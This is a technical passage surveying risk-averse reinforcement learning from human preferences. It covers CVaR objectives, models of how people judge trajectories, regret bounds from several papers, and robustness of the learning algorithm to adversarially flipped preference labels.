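When outcomes depend on luck, comparing outcomes may not reveal how bad a rare failure is. The short route succeeds in 90% of clips, so a judge who compares outcomes prefers it to the long route about 90% of the time. If the penalty for getting stuck were 500 points instead of 50, the short route's average return would fall to −41, but the judge would still prefer it just as often.

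Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. The gamble is better on average only if the prize exceeds 10. A consistent judge who compares outcomes ranks winning above the safe result, and the safe result above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so no number of these answers shows which action is better. A judge who compares decisions prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, whichever outcome the clip shows.

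Random errors in people's answers help in theory, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a gap from how often people choose the worse option. In practice, they help very little here, because the model predicts that people would choose the safe result over a win only once in about 8,100 comparisons for a prize of 9, and once in about 60,000 for a prize of 11.

The human evidence does not settle which kind of judgement people make when luck is involved. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short drives by a delivery van on a grid. The regret model predicted their choices better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. However, nothing in that task depended on chance. The regret model could have predicted better simply because it accounts for where a drive starts and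 ends, including whether the van finishes near its destination.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) separates these two possibilities with a third model, *change in expected return*. This model adds a segment's rewards to the value of its final state and subtracts the value of its first state. The result reflects future prospects, as regret does, but also luck. For example, a clip that ends as the robot's wheel starts to sink gets a low score, even if crossing the loose ground was the best decision.

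They also found that designers can influence how people judge. Showing people the calculated reward or regret of each segment brought their choices close to the intended model, and so did training them to use that model. However, the training failed to transfer to a new task for one of the models, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects only in some settings. The experiments did not address risk aversion, but the researchers suggest that similar methods might work for it.

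Mistaking one kind of judgement for the other can cancel the effect of CVaR. Knox and colleagues showed in their later work that if people judge by regret but the reward is fitted as if they judged by summed reward, the learned "reward" approximates the *advantage*, $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the yard, the long route then gets a reward of −1, and the short route gets 0 whether or not the robot gets stuck. The short route therefore has a CVaR of 0 at every level, so an agent that maximises CVaR takes it, just as a risk-neutral agent would.

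Judges who dislike risk, by contrast, prefer the long route even when they see the short one succeed. The learned reward then already includes their caution, and adding CVaR may count that caution twice. Designers who plan to train for CVaR should therefore ask people to judge how trips turned out, and use separate questions about lotteries to find out how much risk those people accept. If the designers instead ask whether the decisions were good, an ordinary average may be a better objective than CVaR.

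### Guarding against a range of attitudes

If several attitudes to risk remain plausible after a few questions, the agent could choose an action that does well under all of them. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* does this with worst-case quantile weights. The designer does not have to pick a single CVaR level, but still has to choose how far the weights can move from equal ones. The researchers chose this distance using separate test layouts, and made it 50 times smaller for the indoor drones than for the marine vessels, so it reflects what worked in simulation rather than what risks people accept. The drones reached the goal in 84.3% of trips with the worst-case rule and in 84.0% when the same trained network maximised the mean, which is no clear benefit.

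Taking the worst case over a range of CVaR levels is even less of a compromise, because the most risk-averse person in the group would decide for everyone. CVaR never rises as the level falls, so the worst case over all levels from 0.1 to 1 is always CVaR at 0.1.

Another option is to limit how much a person with any given attitude to risk loses compared with their preferred route. In the yard, a risk-neutral person loses 1 point if the robot takes the long route, while someone who uses CVaR at 0.1 loses 53 points if it takes the short one, so the long route is the better compromise. If the short route failed only 1% of the time, its average return would be 9.4 and its CVaR at 0.1 would be 4. Both people would then prefer it, and a robot that still took the long route would be more cautious than either of them.

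## What can be proved about risk-averse learning from preferences?

A designer who has chosen a CVaR level might want a guarantee that an agent will find the best policy for it. Xu and colleagues prove that UA-PbRL's reward updates converge, but this does not show how well the trained agent performs. Other theorems bound the performance of agents that learn from comparisons and aim for a high CVaR.

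These theorems measure *regret*, the total shortfall in CVaR against the best policy while the agent learns. (The regret model of human choice used the word for single decisions.) If the agent uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$ and the best policy is $\pi^*$, its regret after $K$ episodes is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi^*)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi_k)\big].$$

In the yard at $\alpha=0.1$, the long route has a CVaR of 3 and the short route has a CVaR of −50, so each trip on the short route adds 53 to the regret, even if the robot gets through. A robot that takes the short route 20 times and always takes the long route after that has a total regret of 1,060. After 1,000 trips, this averages 1.06 per trip, and the average keeps falling. The theorems typically show that regret grows with $\sqrt K$. The average regret then falls with $1/\sqrt K$, so cutting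 it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes.

An agent can have low regret without being careful while it learns. The usual strategy is optimism, in which the agent keeps a *confidence set* of all the rewards consistent with the comparisons so far and picks the policy with the highest CVaR under the most favourable of them. A robot that doesn't know how bad it is to get stuck would try the loose ground until the comparisons ruled out the favourable rewards. UA-PbRL, which learns offline, is pessimistic instead.

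### Nested CVaR and long episodes

*Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such guarantee for risk-averse learning from human feedback. Its objective is nested CVaR, which the paper calls iterated CVaR. The guarantee assumes that a trajectory's true reward is a sum of step rewards from a known class of functions, and that the environment also belongs to a known class. It also assumes that the probability of a person preferring one trajectory to another is a known function of the difference in their rewards, such as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. After each episode, a person compares the new trajectory with a reference trajectory recorded at the start.

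For episodes of $H$ steps, the regret is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{K H^3}{\alpha^{H+1}}}\left(\sqrt{H D_P}+\sqrt{\frac{D_R}{m}}\right)\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. $D_P$ and $D_R$ measure how varied the possible environments and rewards are, and $m$ is the smallest slope of the choice function.

At $\alpha=0.1$, the power of $\alpha$ multiplies this bound by about 3,200 for six steps and 316,000 for ten. Chen and colleagues prove that exponential growth with episode length is unavoidable in the worst case, even when the agent knows the rewards. This growth comes from nested CVaR itself. Suppose the agent reaches a state only after three bad outcomes in a row, each with probability 0.1. It gets there about once in 1,000 episodes, but nested CVaR at 0.1 evaluates the policy as if it always did.

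### Rewards for whole trajectories

Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, cover both nested and static risk. Their measures are weighted averages of the quantiles of the return, which include CVaR. The reward no longer has to be a sum over steps, but it must be linear in known features of the whole trajectory. The numbers of states $S$ and actions $A$ must be finite. With $D$ trajectory features, the regret for static CVaR is at most

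$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(S^2A\,H^{3/2}+D\right)\sqrt K\right).$$

This bound has no power of $\alpha$ whose exponent grows with episode length. The nested bound also has a factor of $1/\alpha$, but it grows as the rarest reachable state becomes rarer. If a policy reaches some state only once in 10,000 episodes, this adds a factor of 100. Zhao and colleagues show that such a factor is unavoidable in some cases.

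In RA-PbRL, a person compares trajectories from two current policies, and both count towards the regret. Zhao and colleagues object that with Chen and colleagues' fixed reference, one side of the comparison never improves, so the regret grows in proportion to $K$. This objection matters if the agent has to act out the reference each time. If the reference is a recording, as in Chen and colleagues' algorithm, showing it again adds no regret.

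RA-PbRL had lower regret than two earlier algorithms in a small test with four states, three actions and six steps. Because rewards belong to whole trajectories, its policy may depend on the entire history. Even this test has nearly a million possible histories by the sixth step. The theory assumes that the agent can compute the best policy for any model, and Zhao and colleagues list the computation this requires as future work. They also tested a simplified version on HalfCheetah, with 10,000 comparisons generated from the true reward, but the theorems do not cover HalfCheetah's continuous states and actions.

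### Static CVaR with honest answers

Ni and Lai studied static CVaR with honest answers in a 2026 conference paper, where they counted the samples and comparisons an agent needs. Their September 2026 paper on corrupted feedback bounds regret instead, and includes honest answers as a special case. It assumes that rewards add up over steps and are linear in $d$ known features. A person compares each new trajectory once with a fixed reference. If the agent knows how the environment behaves, its regret is at most

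$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}\right)$$

plus smaller terms, where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the choice function.

The square root of $1/\alpha$ comes from the way CVaR reweights trajectories: the weights average 1 and none exceeds $1/\alpha$. Let $q_k$ be the weight of the trajectory in episode $k$, and $W_k$ the remaining uncertainty about its reward. The regret is then roughly at most the sum of $q_kW_k$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

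$$\sum_k q_kW_k\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k W_k^2}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}\;\sqrt{\sum_k W_k^2}.$$

The last step holds because $q_k^2\le q_k/\alpha$ and the weights sum to about $K$. Every comparison reduces the uncertainty, so the sum of $W_k^2$ grows only logarithmically with $K$. The average shortfall per episode falls as $1/\sqrt{\alpha K}$, as if only the episodes in the tail counted as data. At $\alpha=0.1$, the agent needs ten times as many episodes as a risk-neutral one for the same guarantee.

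The slope $\kappa$ can matter much more than $\alpha$. For the logistic function, the slope is 0.25 when two trajectories have equal rewards, 0.197 when they differ by 1, and 0.0066 when they differ by 5. A robot that gets stuck in the yard scores 53 less than one on the long route, which gives a slope of about $10^{-23}$ and makes the bound useless. Almost every answer will favor the long route, so the answers provide little information about how bad getting stuck is. Ni and Lai avoid this problem by assuming that reward differences stay within a small range. Gu's *Ladder-BAI* studies the same problem in a simpler setting without states. Comparing everything with a weak fixed reference can make learning exponentially slower as the range of rewards grows, so Gu's algorithm repeatedly replaces the reference with the best option found so far.

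The constants are also large. With two features, reward differences of at most 1, $\alpha=0.2$ and 95% confidence, the full version of Ni and Lai's bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 850,000 episodes. The formulas are therefore more useful for understanding how regret grows than for estimating how many comparisons a project needs.

If the agent must also learn how the environment behaves, the bound gains a term that grows with $\sqrt K/\alpha$. Errors in the estimated probability of failure affect CVaR more than the mean. If the short route fails in at most 10% of trips, misjudging its failure rate by one percentage point shifts its estimated mean return by 0.6 and its estimated CVaR at 0.1 by 6.

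### What a false label can do

Ni and Lai's main result allows an adversary to see each honest answer and flip up to $C$ of them. Suppose the robot gets stuck in only two comparisons, both against the long route, and the adversary flips one. Getting stuck then has one win and one loss, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives it the same reward as the long route, 3 instead of −50. This raises the short route's estimated mean return from 4 to 9.3 and its estimated CVaR at 0.1 from −50 to 3. Flipping one of hundreds of comparisons between successful trips would barely change either estimate.

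To limit this damage, Ni and Lai give less weight to comparisons about which the model knows little. Before the answer arrives, the algorithm computes a score $u$, which is high if earlier comparisons reveal little about the features in which the new trajectory differs from the reference. The comparison's weight is

$$w=\min\{1,\;\chi/u\},$$

where $\chi$ is a fixed threshold. With $\chi=0.1$, a comparison with $u=1$ counts as a tenth of a comparison, and one with $u=0.2$ counts as half. The product $wu$ never exceeds 0.1, so 20 flipped answers can widen the confidence set's radius by at most 2. Without the weights, the allowance for the same flips could be 20.

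The regret is then at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}\right)$$

when the environment is known. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from honest but noisy answers. The second is the cost of the flips, and it comes from learning more slowly. Ni and Lai set $\chi$ low enough that the flips widen the confidence set by no more than ordinary noise does. The algorithm then learns less from each down-weighted comparison, and any of those trajectories can have a CVaR weight of up to $1/\alpha$. An honest report of a rare accident also counts for less, at least until similar reports accumulate.

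The table shows how much each bound grows in a six-step task when $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.1. The factors apply to different objectives, so they can't be used to rank the algorithms.

| Bound | Factor |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, nested CVaR | 3,200 |
| Zhao and colleagues, static CVaR | 10 |
| Ni and Lai, honest answers | 3.2 |
| Ni and Lai, flipped answers | 10 |
| Ni and Lai, learning the environment | 10 |

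Ignoring constants and logarithms, the flips add more to the bound than ordinary noise does once $C$ exceeds $\sqrt{\alpha K}$. Over 10,000 episodes, this threshold is 100 flips for a risk-neutral agent but only 32 at $\alpha=0.1$. If an adversary flips a fixed share of the answers, the second term grows in proportion to $K$, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the average shortfall vanishes. The designer must also know an upper limit on $C$ in advance. Ordinary random mistakes need not count towards $C$, because the choice function can include them.

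### Four attacks in simulation

Ni and Lai tested the method in a two-step task with nine possible policies and four outcomes, at $\alpha=0.2$. They simulated greedy, random, truth-aware and misleading-target attacks, each of which flipped 20 of 6,000 answers, and ran ten trials per test. With a known environment, the average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 for the weighted method, and between 5,367 and 5,505 for a version that allowed for flips but gave every comparison full weight. When the agent also had to learn the environment, the average regret was between 3,559 and 3,630 for the weighted method, and between 5,943 and 6,026 for the other version.

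The type of attack made little difference, which suggests that most of the regret came from exploring a wide confidence set and not from the flips themselves. A third method, which ignored possible flips, sometimes had lower regret than the other two because its confidence set was smaller. But under the truth-aware attack with 80 flips, its confidence set failed to contain the true reward in every trial, while the other two methods' sets always contained it. The experiments therefore support using weighting to make a guaranteed method more efficient, but they do not show that a designer who cares only about regret over 6,000 episodes should use weighting.

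### Chance in the world, uncertainty in the reward

These theorems all assume one fixed true reward for each trajectory and apply CVaR to the environment's randomness, so none of them covers the risk that UA-PbRL is meant to avoid. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy has only one possible return, so its CVaR is the same at every level. A risk-averse agent and a risk-neutral one would then have the same objective, however little either knew about the reward. Uncertainty about the reward affects only exploration, where optimism makes the agent seek out that uncertainty.

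The assumptions about rewards also exclude most practical systems. Ni and Lai, like Zhao and colleagues, need features that the designer knows in advance, whereas a deep network learns its own. Chen and colleagues allow more general reward functions, but their bound is useful only if $D_R$ is small, which they do not show for deep networks. The optimistic algorithms also have to search over policies and plausible rewards together. Ni and Lai could do this exactly by enumeration because their task had only nine policies. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces optimism with randomised exploration, which is easier to compute and still has regret guarantees, but its results do not address risk aversion.

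Three results from 2026 come closer to parts of the problem. In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) study learning from offline data. Their algorithm lowers its estimates where data are sparse, and the data need to cover only what the best policy would do. But the agent is given the rewards, the states and actions are finite, and the risk measure is a nested entropic risk measure instead of CVaR. The amount of data needed can grow with $e^{|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}$, where a larger positive $\beta$ means more caution. This factor is about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, and they prove that such exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

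The other two papers concern language models. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* considers the risk that a model with a good average win rate fails for particular prompts or judges. That risk has more to do with disagreement than with having too few comparisons. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the learned reward as an imperfect stand-in for what people want, but it optimises worst-case regret instead of the CVaR of a learned reward distribution.

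A guarantee for UA-PbRL would have to link the width of its reward distributions to the actual errors in its rewards.
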